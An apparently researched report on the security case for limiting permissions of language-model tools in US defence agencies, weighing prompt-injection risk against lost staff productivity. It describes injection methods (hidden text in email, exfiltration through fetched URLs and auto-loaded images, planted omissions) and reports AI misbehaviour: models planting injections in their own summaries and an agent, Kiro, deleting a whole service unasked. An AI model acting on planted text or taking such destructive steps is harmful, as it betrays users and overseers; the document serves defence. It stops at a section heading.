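# What restricting language-model tools costs military and agency staff, and whether it drives them to unapproved chatbots

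## What are the tools, and what does it mean to restrict them?

A language-model tool is software that runs on a large language model, a statistical system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Staff type a request in ordinary language, and the tool drafts, summarises or translates text, or answers questions. Many tools also search an organisation's files, and some send email, book meetings or update records in other systems. An agent is a tool that carries out several steps on its own, calling other software as it goes.

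Governments have given these tools to their staff quickly, and security offices have limited what the tools can access, mainly because of prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an outsider places text in an email, web page or document, the model reads it, and the tool follows the outsider's instructions. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), a white paper for US state and local governments, attackers are already testing the technique for stealing sensitive information and getting into networks. Limiting the tool makes such an attack less harmful, but it also stops staff from using the tool for some of the work they wanted it for. An employee who finds the approved tool too weak can paste a work document into a commercial chatbot at home.

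### From request to action

The simplest tool is a text box. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request as one stretch of text, called the context, and answers by continuing it. In most office tools, the software first searches a collection of documents and copies passages that look relevant into the context alongside the request. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets a general-purpose model answer questions about an office's own files.

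Actions work the same way. The developer gives the model a list of programs it may call, with a description of each. To look up Tuesday's calendar entries, for instance, the model writes a call in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the call and copies the result into the context, and the model continues. An agent repeats this loop until the task is finished. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries, including two from the United States, list the parts of an agent as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Anything the tools or memory return goes into the same context as the user's request.

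Suppose a supply clerk asks the tool to summarise the morning's email. The software copies six messages into the model's context. One, from a caterer, ends with a line in white type on a white background telling any assistant that summarises the message to add that Thursday's meeting has moved to Room 12. The clerk cannot see the line, but the model receives it as ordinary text and may well put the meeting in Room 12 in its summary. If the tool can only write summaries, the clerk goes to the wrong room. If it can also edit calendars, the same line could lead it to move the meeting for everyone. If it can search files and send mail, a malicious line could instruct it to send out files.

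A human assistant would question orders from a caterer. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the model's failure to do so to how it works. The model takes in commands and other material as a single run of tokens and predicts the next token. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form. Programmers fixed that by sending their own commands and the typed-in data to the database separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that language models will never have an equivalent fix.

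Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, mark where the data begins and ends, or screen for suspicious text. These measures make injection attacks harder but don't rule them out. He therefore advises treating injection as a risk that remains after every fix, and relying on limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model. He adds that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have picked a poor use for a language model.

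### Two principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing secure systems, and two of them underlie the current argument about such limits.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The military's need-to-know rule is an example. Least privilege mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators with fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. The US National Security Agency applied the same reasoning to agents when it announced the six-agency guidance, warning that an agent with too many privileges can make a single compromise more damaging (NSA, 2026). In one scenario from the guidance, an organisation tries to reduce friction by giving a purchasing agent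 broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking these actions.

Least privilege is awkward to apply to a language-model tool because an administrator needs to know what the tool's job is before setting its permissions. A payroll program has one job, but a language-model tool does whatever the next person types. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the handling of underspecified objectives as one of the differences between agents and earlier systems. The administrator therefore has to guess what access the tool will need. Permissions that fit ordinary requests will block the rare complicated one, but allowing for it gives the tool far more access than it usually needs.

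The other principle is psychological acceptability. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that protection must be easy to use, so that people routinely apply it correctly, and that it should match the user's own picture of what needs protecting, so that they make fewer mistakes. They were thinking of users who misapply a mechanism. The principle could plausibly extend to users who leave the protected system and do the work somewhere else, but that claim needs its own evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat any of their eight principles as absolute, and saw a violation as a sign of possible trouble that deserved a careful look. That matters here because the smallest workable set of permissions may be smaller than the set people will put up with, so the two principles can conflict.

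### Sensitive data and who signs for the risk

Much of the material in a government office is neither public nor secret. In the United States, a large part of it is labeled controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires the government to protect. The Department of Defense sorts cloud services by the data they may hold. In DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a briefing from the agency that runs the department's shared networks, Impact Level 2 covers information approved for public release, Level 4 covers CUI, Level 5 (IL5) covers CUI and national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. IL5 is therefore the highest level short of classified material, and it suits CUI that needs more protection than usual. An impact level describes the cloud environment, not whether a model running there will follow a planted instruction.

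The authorizing official is the senior official who accepts the security risk of running a system and answers for it. This official's formal permission to run the system, often with conditions, is called an authority to operate (ATO). Under STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024), the authorizing official also decides which impact level a mission needs for its CUI. Shadow AI is staff's use of AI tools or features for official work without the organisation's approval. This includes using a private chatbot account, or an AI feature that a vendor switches on in familiar software before anyone has reviewed it.

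GenAI.mil is the Department of Defense's platform for commercial language models. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, though only Congress can change the name officially.) The platform opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. The launch release from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), described every tool on it as certified for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and Impact Level 5 (IL5). OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model were added on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that a plan to include Anthropic's Claude collapsed when the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous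 weapons. The ChatGPT version offers chat, files, projects and custom assistants, according to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. With Gemini, staff can also build their own agents for multi-step tasks without writing code, a function that the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* opened to all three million personnel. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that the platform had more than two million users in a single week.

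### Four things to restrict

"Locking down" a tool like this can mean different measures. An administrator can limit what the tool reads, what it may do, where its output may go, or who may use it, and each limit stops a different part of an attack.

Limiting what a tool can read keeps planted text out of its context and keeps valuable files out of reach if an attacker has already redirected the tool. The risk of planted text depends on the source. In June 2026 the department began moving GAMECHANGER, a search service with more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). An outsider would have trouble adding text to that collection, but anyone with the address can write to an inbox, and the open web is also exposed. The launch release for GenAI.mil presented Gemini's connection to Google Search as a way to make answers more reliable, while the six agencies name web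 search as a path for injection. Both are right, because fresh outside text corrects the model's errors but can also include text planted by an attacker.

Restrictions can also limit the actions a tool can take. A read-only tool can look up information but cannot change, send or delete anything. Saltzer and Schroeder already separated permission to read from permission to write, and the Australian Signals Directorate gives an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of a permission that is too broad. Its guidance also describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Human approval is a middle option between read-only access and free action, where the tool prepares a step and a person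 confirms it.

A tool that cannot change anything may still leak information. If it has read a sensitive file, a reply to an outside address, or even the wording of a web search, can reveal the contents. Limits on output address this risk. In the 1975 paper, confinement means letting a program have data while making sure that it cannot release them. The paper mentions ADEPT, a system of the time that tracked the classification of every input to a file and labeled the output with the highest one. This approach is now called information-flow control. Software labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks any action that would move them somewhere the label does not allow. The tool can then read widely, but a harmless sentence can inherit a restrictive label from another file the tool has read.

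The most familiar limit is on who may use the tool, but it is the weakest against injection. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that GenAI.mil admits only people who hold the department's common access card and are on its unclassified network, and that a green banner reminds them what they may and may not share. The access rule keeps outsiders from typing requests, but the caterer in the example didn't need an account, because the clerk's own tool fetched the message. User limits do reduce the number of people whose access an attacker could use, and they help against insiders like the one who wanted the firewall logs deleted.

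The limits can also substitute for one another. David C passes on a rule of thumb from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a tool could read a stranger's email, but while doing so it would have no more privileges than the stranger. Taken literally, the rule would forbid an assistant to read an outside supplier's message and then update the internal delivery schedule, which is the sort of chore staff would like to hand over.

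### The dispute

The US government has officially urged both caution and wide use. The NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, co-wrote the advice that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad access to sensitive data. The department's announcement of Agent Designer suggests that analysts use their agents to turn images containing controlled unclassified information (CUI) into memos. When GenAI.mil opened, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce that AI should be part of their daily work.

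The argument for tight limits is that prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the tool reads, cannot make the tool do anything it lacks permission to do. The limits also make the tool less useful. If it cannot open the mailbox, it cannot summarise the mail, and someone has to do it by hand. Staff may also respond to a weak tool by pasting official text into a commercial chatbot that the department has not approved, where none of the limits apply. How much this risk should count against tight limits depends on why staff use outside chatbots. If they do so because the approved tool is too weak, loosening the limits could lower the total risk. If they do so out of habit, or because the commercial product is already open on their phone, loosening the limits would increase the injection risk and bring hardly any of them back.

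## Why limit permissions instead of fixing prompt injection in the model?

As of late 2026, developers have made a lot of progress in fixing prompt injection in the model. The security case for limiting permissions is that some attacks still get through, and nobody can predict which ones will.

### How often injection still works

OpenAI published results for its GPT-6 Sol model in October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 97.13% of attacks that arrived in outside material, so roughly one in 35 of the latter worked. The lower figure matters more for an office tool, since the caterer in the earlier example never types into the clerk's chat. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports the same gap for GPT-5.6.

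Attack success rates were mostly higher in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor. The company planted attacks modelled on real ones in realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and counted how often the attacker achieved something serious, such as stealing data or installing ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, 33.3% against Grok 4.7 and 91.4% against the older Grok 4.5. PromptArmor advertises its high success rates against leading models, so it had a reason to look for attacks that work, as a foreign intelligence service would. GenAI.mil offers models from the Gemini, GPT and Grok families, and an office's risk of a successful attack depends heavily on the exact version it runs.

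The choice of test matters about as much. Claude Opus 5 has at least three published scores. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own browser test, and that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. PromptArmor's figure for the same model is 10.0%. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), assuming the scenarios were a random sample of what the model will meet.

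Vendors' figures often describe a model with filters around it. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without Anthropic's safeguards, and 0.5% with them. Anthropic explains in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the test report released with a model) that its injection tests include a filter that can pass a request to an older model, which answers instead. An agency that runs a model without the vendor's filters therefore can't assume it will get the vendor's rate. Finished products can also do much worse than the best models. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers a review of 100 agents already in use, of which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. That was in June, before the autumn's models came out.

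### Why a low rate still matters

An error rate of 1% would be tolerable in a spell-checker, because nobody is trying to cause its errors, but a prompt-injection attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this is about 63%. Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate for an attacker who adapts and combines known techniques, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* rightly treats that as a meaningful risk.

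Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can overstate the risk from repeated attempts. Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, found a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula would predict 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The gap is probably because some targets resist nearly every attack, so later attempts mostly go to targets that have already resisted earlier ones. When targets differ in this way, the formula gives an upper limit, although an attacker who learns from each failure could exceed it.

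Even so, repeated attacks remain a serious problem. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical desktop worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards. The two settings differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of permissions, but the model appeared far more vulnerable on the desktop.

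An attacker needs only one email for each attempt on a government office, and can spread a thousand attempts across a thousand clerks rather than sending them all to one. If every clerk uses the same model, the same message will tend to succeed or fail with many of them together, so sending a thousand copies is much less effective than sending a thousand different attacks. Security staff may also notice a flood of odd messages. Neither obstacle does much to stop a patient attacker who varies the wording.

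### Limits inside and outside the model

Training a model to ignore planted instructions lowers p, as does screening for suspicious text. A permission limit instead restricts what the attacker gets when an attempt succeeds.

Suppose the caterer's hidden line is an instruction for the clerk's tool to send the unit's supply file to an outside address. A well-trained model will probably ignore it. If it doesn't, it writes a call to the mail program, and ordinary software checks whether that call is allowed before running it. If that software blocks all mail to outside addresses, the attacker won't get the file, no matter what text fooled the model.

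Microsoft uses both approaches, PYMNTS reports. It marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and it has developed FIDES, which uses information-flow control to block indirect injection deterministically, meaning by a fixed rule with no element of chance. Peters-Gill and colleagues have worked on the harder case of agents that pass work to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that no attack succeeded against their safeguard in one benchmark, though it reduced the number of tasks completed in another. Blocking every attack in a test is stronger evidence for a fixed rule than for a well-trained model, whose result covers only the attacks that were tried, because a correctly written rule also stops attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided they need the action it forbids.

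Most published defences that have been tested against attackers who adapt to them have turned out much weaker than their first results suggested. This is a reason to discount any low attack success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks. VentureBeat points out, for example, that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services.

Permission limits still apply when an agent follows bad instructions that no outsider wrote. When a long task fills an agent's context, the agent writes itself a summary and continues from that. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* relays an OpenAI report that some models in training planted injections for themselves in these summaries. A filter on incoming email would not screen that text.

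Limits set outside the model also have a weakness, because an attacker can still exploit the permissions that remain. If the tool may email anyone in the department, text planted by an attacker can make it do so. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted program to misuse its greater ones. How well the limits protect an office therefore depends on how well the administrator has guessed which permissions are dangerous.

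### Three capabilities to keep apart

One rule of thumb for that guess is that a single agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted input and a way to communicate outward. Stealing data through prompt injection requires all three, because the attacker has to get instructions in, find something worth taking and get it out. Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three, and Cross describes a flaw in it, EchoLeak, that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, so an administrator can choose the one the office will miss least.

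The three-capability rule is meant to prevent data theft, but planted text can do other damage. A related guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, also counts the ability to change things, and allows an agent two of its three capabilities. In a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, Simon Willison objected that the guideline marks untrusted input plus the ability to change things as safe, even though that pair can cause harm without private data. The planted line that moves Thursday's meeting for everyone is an example. His objection seems right, so an office following the three-capability rule still needs to decide separately which tools should be read-only.

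### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), makes this case officially. The NSA announced it on 30 April 2026 and encouraged defence organisations to adopt its measures. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber-security agency, announced it a day later. The guidance is advisory, so authorizing officials can decide otherwise.

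The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call strict least privilege critical. They recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, with credentials that expire when the job is done. Software should check permission at every request, because an approval given at start-up may no longer be valid. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on old approvals after an attacker has taken over a scheduling component, and the attacker reaches billing and refunds. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to logs. The agencies also recommend splitting work among roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" to keep dangerous capabilities apart.

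The agencies want agents confined to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with controls that stop them from drifting into riskier ones. They also suggest asking whether to use an agent at all, since an office might do better to drop a low-value process than to automate it.

The agencies say a person should approve actions with serious consequences, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need this approval. A request to delete logs, for example, should stay in quarantine until someone has reviewed it. For moderate stakes the agencies accept approval by several agents, and for high stakes they want a human to approve as well. They also concede that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which is a problem for any scheme that relies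 on a person reading each request carefully.

To make recovery easier, the agencies also advise organisations to classify actions by how likely, harmful and reversible they are, keep a way to return an agent to a known good state, and isolate agents so that one failure doesn't spread. They recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They don't estimate how much efficiency will be lost or discuss what staff might do if the approved tool becomes too weak to be useful.

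The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is one of the six, but the joint guidance is stricter than David C's earlier post for the centre. He left each organisation to judge whether it could accept the remaining risk, whereas the guidance settles much of that question by ruling out sensitive work.

### The case for loosening

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that no agentic system was secure against prompt injection (quoted in Willison, 2025). That December, OpenAI still called it a persistent threat that was unlikely to disappear soon (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats*, 2025). In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic described Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cherny was promoting his company's model, but the measurements broadly support his claim. In Gray Swan's test,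 the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

A limit on permissions becomes less valuable as prompt injection succeeds less often. The expected loss it prevents is roughly the chance of a successful attack times the harm the attack would do. If the chance falls to a fifth and the harm stays the same, the limit prevents a fifth as much loss, but staff still lose the same amount of work to it. A restriction that made sense for the models of 2025 could easily do more harm than good by 2027 and still be in force, because someone has to sign off on removing it.

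The Five Eyes guidance recommends giving agents more access in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce it. But it also warns that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. It sets no date or success rate at which strict limits should end, so an office would have trouble showing that it had met the condition for loosening them.

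Better models alone don't justify loosening permissions, partly because offices will trust them with more consequential tasks. An agent that resists 98% of attacks and can approve payments may be riskier than one that resists 70% and can only write summaries. New attacks also keep appearing. OpenAI's December 2025 warning came with a security update for its Atlas browser agent, after internal testing found a new class of injection. The argument for loosening is therefore strongest where a successful attack would do little harm or staff could easily undo it, as with changes to a draft or a personal calendar. It is much weaker for sending controlled unclassified information (CUI) outside the department, because nobody can recall the data.

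## Which parts of a staff task does each restriction take away?

A permission limit that stops a tool from changing anything still lets it do a lot of the work in jobs that are mostly reading and writing. It takes away more of the work in jobs that mostly involve making changes in another system.

Suppose a supply officer takes 60 minutes to order a replacement pump (the example and its timings are invented). The officer spends 15 minutes finding the stock and purchase records, 15 comparing emails from vendors, 15 drafting a request, 10 entering it in the ordering system and 5 notifying the people waiting for the pump. The table shows the most time a language-model tool could save at each of six levels of permission, from tightest to loosest.

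| What the tool may do | Steps it can help with | Most it could save |
|---|---|---|
| Read pasted text only | Comparing, drafting | 30 minutes, less time for copying |
| Read uploaded files | Comparing, drafting | 30 minutes, less time for uploading |
| Search internal records, read-only | Finding, comparing, drafting | 45 minutes |
| Search internal records and the open web, read-only | Finding, comparing, drafting | 45 minutes |
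| Take actions that a person must approve | All five | 60 minutes, less time for approving |
| Take actions without approval | All five | 60 minutes |

These figures are upper limits, since they assume the tool finishes its steps instantly and nobody checks the results. Even then, read-only access leaves 15 minutes of work, because the officer still has to type the request into the ordering system and tell people about it. A draft that follows the order of the form's fields might speed up the typing a little, but only write access removes the need for it.

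Checking the tool's output reduces the savings further. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), the message that made GenAI.mil the service's standard platform, requires staff to verify any output before official use and holds them accountable for what they produce with the platform. If the officer spends 10 minutes comparing the tool's findings with the original records and emails, read-only access saves at most 35 minutes.

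### Pasted text and uploaded files

When the tool can read only pasted text, the officer finds the records, copies the vendors' emails into a chat, and asks for a comparison and then a draft. The tool can't find anything the officer has missed. An injected instruction can reach only the pasted text, but it can still distort the answer. If one vendor's email contains a hidden line telling the model to rank that vendor first, the officer may well copy that line along with the visible text.

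Uploading whole files removes the need to copy text and makes it practical to work with longer documents. In January 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps said users could upload PDF, Word and plain-text files to GenAI.mil and get answers drawn from them. The officer still has to know which files matter and collect them. Rugge and Schaeffer's *A first look at GenAI.mil* describes an analyst on the early platform having to upload the same intelligence reports again for every new query.

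Some logistics work fits within this limit. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggests that logisticians use the military version of ChatGPT to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and to draft transportation requirements. Uploads are enough for both tasks if someone has already gathered the updates. Uploaded files carry more risk than pasted text, though. An 80-page vendor catalogue can contain a planted line that the officer will never read, and that line can distort what the tool reports about every other file in the same chat.

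Despite its name, Agent Designer mostly began at this level, with the open web added. Google says its agents can, for example, draft meeting papers and award submissions, list action items from calls, and break a large goal into a checklist (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates (assessments of what an operation would require), which a person is supposed to review before submitting.

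The department's announcement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’*, promised agents that could take in various data sources. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, an opinion piece from spring 2026, the defence contractor Silas Schaeffer found that the agents could use only public sources and uploaded files, and could not reach email or SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. Schaeffer built an agent that wrote a news brief every morning, but it could not email the brief to the team, or even to Schaeffer, so a person had to deliver it.

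### Searching internal records

Internal search can do the first 15 minutes of the supply officer's work if it covers the right records. The policy search that the CDAO moved into GenAI.mil could find the rule on buying pumps but not the number of pumps in stock.

To answer questions about stock, the tool would need something like the War Data Platform, the department's central store of logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data. Olness (2026), in *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, a briefing from the Defense Standardization Program Office, shows the difference using a standard for testing microcircuits. Given only the uploaded standard, the tool can summarise the thermal shock test. If it also had live data, an engineer could ask which microcircuits bought in the past 24 months had failed that test, who supplied them and which alternatives do better. Olness writes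 that GenAI.mil and the platform already work together on the unclassified network, but labels the microcircuit example "visionary" and used an AI tool to prepare the briefing. The briefing is decent evidence of where the department is heading, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary supply officer could do in August.

Microsoft 365 Copilot could use internal records earlier, because Microsoft released a version for the department's own IL5 cloud in August 2025. *New AI capabilities available for Government environments* (Carlson, 2025) lists chat with access to work files and meetings, and email summaries and draft replies in Outlook. An officer with a licence could therefore compare the vendors' emails without copying them anywhere.

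According to Olness, the tool on the War Data Platform inherits the user's permissions, so staff cannot use it to query datasets they are not allowed to see. This is less effective against prompt injection. A supply officer can open far more data than one pump order requires, and an instruction planted in a vendor's email could direct the tool to any of it. To apply least privilege properly, an administrator would have to set permissions for the task as well as for the person.

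Wide search also creates a risk even without an attacker. Olness warns that quickly combining unclassified requirements with unclassified deployment data can produce classified information. A person with a spreadsheet could do the same, but more slowly, leaving more time to notice the problem.

### Adding the open web

Access to the open web doesn't raise the ceiling in the pump example, but it could improve the result. The tool could compare a vendor's price with public prices, or find that the manufacturer has stopped making the part. Most of the material for market research is outside the department, so losing the web would remove most of the tool's benefit for that task.

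GenAI.mil and Copilot began with opposite limits. Gemini on GenAI.mil could search the web, but the U.S. Marine Corps listed a connection to its internal data as a future function. Copilot in the department's cloud could search internal files, but Carlson notes that web search was off unless an administrator enabled it. Microsoft set the same default in GCC High, its cloud for defence agencies and contractors that handle CUI, to keep sensitive data from leaving the protected environment.

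Both arrangements make data theft harder under the three-capability rule because each limits one of the capabilities. Copilot had private data and outsiders' email, but no web search through which to send anything out. GenAI.mil had web access, but its only private data was what users typed or uploaded. Any CUI in those uploads was still at risk.

Connecting GenAI.mil to the War Data Platform could put all three capabilities in one place. Olness describes the platform's queries as bypassing the open web. But one of the suggested prompts is for a summary of industry trends in 5G and a comparison with the department's own inventory, which would normally require both web pages and inventory data. If both end up in the same context, an attacker who had planted text on one of the pages could try to make the model send the inventory data out with its next web request.

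When a tool fetches a web page, it sends the page's full address to the page's server. An attacker can plant an instruction for the model to fetch an address on the attacker's site with a contract price added to the end, then read the price in the site's log. An ordinary search query is safer in this respect because it goes to the search company. An administrator who allows searches but blocks the tool from opening arbitrary addresses prevents much of this leakage, but the tool must then base its answers on search excerpts instead of whole pages.

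### What read-only leaves open

A read-only tool cannot act itself, but its output can mislead a person who can. Suppose a vendor hides text instructing the model to leave out a rival's lower price. The officer reads a comparison that looks complete, picks the more expensive pump and enters the order by hand. The vendor has changed a record in the ordering system through the officer, and no permission check would have stopped the order because the officer is authorized to enter it.

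Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. The officer can check a wrong price against the email it came from, but nothing in the summary shows that a bid is missing. Olness advises staff to follow the tool's citations and also to search the original document by hand, in case the tool dropped some context. The advice is about ordinary model errors, but a manual search would also catch a planted omission. However, an officer who rereads every vendor's email to check for omissions has to repeat the 15-minute comparison.

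An attack of this kind can look like a model error. Olness gives the example of a tool that attributes a part's failures to a military standard when the real cause was a supply problem. If a vendor had planted that explanation, the engineer would see the same plausible sentence and would probably assume the model had made a mistake.

Data can also leak from a read-only tool without a web search. If the chat window loads images automatically, a planted instruction can make the model include an image whose address contains part of a confidential file, and the officer's browser sends that address to the attacker's server when it loads the image. Staff may also send data out themselves. If an officer asks the tool for a reply to one vendor and sends it without reading closely, the reply may include a rival's price that a planted instruction made the model add. Blocking outside images prevents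 the first kind of leak and hardly affects the work. The second kind remains possible as long as staff use the tool to help them write to outsiders, which is a large part of why many of them want it.

### Actions with and without approval

Write access with approval saves the officer the last 15 minutes of the pump order, less the time spent checking. If the officer needs two minutes to check the completed form and one to check the notices, it saves 12 minutes. The software does the rest once the officer has read the material and clicked to approve it, whereas someone who reviews a draft from Agent Designer also has to submit it.

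An officer who approves the tool's actions is more likely to catch a strange one than a plausible one. The officer will probably notice an order for 400 pumps, or a notice addressed to an unknown company. But an order for one pump from the wrong vendor looks normal, because the form doesn't show the cheaper bid that the tool left out. An officer who approves forms all day may also stop reading them.

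Functions of this kind have reached the department's cloud. Microsoft's *Declarative agents with Actions available in GCC High and DoD* (2026), an entry on the company's product roadmap, lists Copilot agents that create records, submit requests and start business processes as launched by July 2026. Eleven months earlier, the same cloud had no agents. The entry describes no approval step, so an office that wants one should check that its own setup includes it. Someone also has to connect the ordering system before an agent can save the officer any of the 15 minutes.

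In the pump example, removing approval saves only three more minutes. It matters more for work that arrives at night or in large volumes, because the tool no longer has to wait for someone to approve its actions. But an injected instruction then takes effect immediately, as far as the tool's permissions allow, and the officer may not learn of the order until the pump arrives.

At this level, a tool can also do damage without an attacker. Breaking Defense describes a case, first reported by the Financial Times, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to upgrade a software service but purportedly deleted the whole service to start again. It didn't need human permission, and the outage lasted 13 hours. An approval step would at least have given an engineer the chance to refuse.

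Autonomous agents often start from a trigger, such as the arrival of an email, instead of a user's request. This is convenient for the office, but it also lets an attacker start the agent by sending a message. As of May 2026, Microsoft listed triggers and autonomous agents as unavailable in two of its government clouds in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents.

### When the job is mostly actions

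A read-only tool would probably help less with closing help-desk tickets than with ordering a pump. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ticket about a locked account takes 10 minutes: one to read the request and write a reply, and nine to unlock the account, reset the password in a second system, test the login and close the ticket. The tool can save at most one of the 10 minutes, compared with 45 of 60 for the pump. Opening the tool and pasting in the ticket could easily take up that minute.

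Thirty such tickets take the technician five hours, of which read-only access saves half an hour at best. If the tool could make the changes itself and each approval took a minute, it would save up to four and a half hours. A read-only tool helps more with tickets that need only advice, such as how to set up a printer, because answering the question completes the ticket.

Granting write access carelessly is risky at the help desk, because anyone who can file a ticket can put text in front of the model, and the permissions that make the tool useful also make it dangerous. A planted instruction that makes a read-only tool write a silly reply is a nuisance, but the same instruction could make a tool with write access reset a commander's password and send the new one to the attacker. Requiring a technician's approval helps only if the technician confirms that the commander asked for the reset.

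### Why government versions lack functions

Authorizing officials and local administrators don't choose all of these limits. Microsoft sells Copilot in three US government clouds: GCC, mainly for civilian agencies; GCC High; and DoD, for the Department of Defense. The more isolated clouds tend to have fewer functions. In April 2026, *Continuing our momentum* (Jones, 2026) listed a data-analysis agent for all three clouds. It listed two other functions only for GCC and GCC High: a tool for building agents, and connectors that let Copilot draw on other companies' software and an office's specialised systems. *Power Platform Limitations* (Miller, 2023), updated in March 2026, shows few outside connectors for GCC High or DoD customers, and no Copilot Studio for DoD.

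Microsoft attributes such gaps to how it built these clouds. Functions arrive later than in the commercial version, and the more isolated the cloud, the more tightly the company restricts connections to other firms' software. Microsoft also warns that its data-protection commitments to government customers don't cover outside services that an agency connects through Copilot Studio. These reasons concern where data go and who can see them. A missing connector does keep some planted text away from the model, but it would probably be missing even if models resisted every prompt injection.

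A separate rule on personal data removes work at every level. The U.S. Marine Corps says GenAI.mil may hold CUI but not personally identifiable information or health information. Taken literally, this rule complicates using the tool even for the award submissions in Google's examples, since an award usually goes to a named person.

Other gaps seem to come from unfinished software. Schaeffer writes in DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil could read survey results from a PDF and organise them but could not produce a downloadable spreadsheet, so users copied the text and built one by hand. A supply officer who does this with a vendor comparison loses a meaningful amount of time, and relaxing the limits meant to prevent prompt injection would not change that.

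## How much do injection defences lower task completion in tests?

In published tests, defences against prompt injection have reduced the number of tasks agents complete by anywhere from almost nothing to 100%. The reduction is usually largest when an agent has to read something before it can decide what to do next. Most tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the completion rates are out of date, but comparing defences on the same model still shows the effect of each kind of limit.

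### The AgentDojo benchmark

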